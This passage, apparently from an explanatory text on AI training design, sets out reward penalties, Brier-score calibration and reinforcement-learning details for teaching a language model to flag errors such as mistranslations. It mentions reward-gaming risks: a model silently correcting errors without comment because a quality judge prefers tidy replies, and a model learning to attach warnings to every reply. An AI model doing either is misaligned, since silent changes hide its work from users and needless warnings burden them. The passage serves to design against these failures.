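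The penalty for silent repair, s, should be larger than any loss of quality that a note causes, but smaller than m, the penalty for repeating an error without flagging it. If s is 0 and the judge of quality prefers tidy replies, the model earns more by correcting an error without comment than by flagging it. If s is larger than m, the model loses less by repeating the incorrect "every 2 hours" than by silently correcting it to "every 12 hours". The developer should also penalise a model that changes a correct but surprising statement into a more ordinary one, since this looks like a repair but introduces an error.

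**Calibrated doubt** means that when a model says it is 60% sure of an error, it is right about 60% of the time. To encourage this, the model can state a probability p that a passage is wrong and lose (p − y)², where y is 1 if the passage is wrong and 0 if it isn't. This is the Brier score, which meteorologists use for forecasts. If the model's real belief is b, its expected loss is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²,

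which is smallest when p equals b. A model that is 60% sure and says so expects to lose 0.24, but if it claims 95%, it expects to lose 0.36. Both overconfident corrections and needless hedging therefore cost points.

When errors are rare, this term has little influence. At an error rate of 2%, a model that gives every passage a 2% chance of error loses an average of 0.0196, so even perfect detection would gain less than 0.02 per passage. Including more errors in training strengthens the signal but makes the model overestimate how common they are. If a model trained on half-corrupted text gives a 90% probability of error, the odds are 9 to 1. At a real rate of 2%, those odds become 9 × 0.02/0.98, or a probability of about 16%. Chopra and colleagues dealt with a similar imbalance by adding a constant, which they had estimated from separate data, to the model's internal score for "error". A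 developer could correct stated probabilities in the same way.

Reinforcement learning also works only if the model occasionally flags errors from the start. If all four answers to a prompt miss the error, they receive much the same penalty and the model learns nothing about flagging. If a model flags 2% of errors unprompted, only 8% of groups of four answers would include at least one flag. At 26%, the average rate at which models pointed out flaws in the mathematics study, 70% would.

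A developer could raise the starting rate by telling the model to check for mistranslations, keeping its best replies, and training it to produce those replies without the instruction. A similar instruction worked well in the mathematics study, so this may yield plenty of good replies. The training data should include many replies that raise no flag because the translation is correct, or the model will learn to add a warning every time.

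The final test should use natural errors and languages that were not used in training. It should also repeat the two controls, because a model trained to flag more errors may also have started to wrongly flag surprising news or the "second plant".
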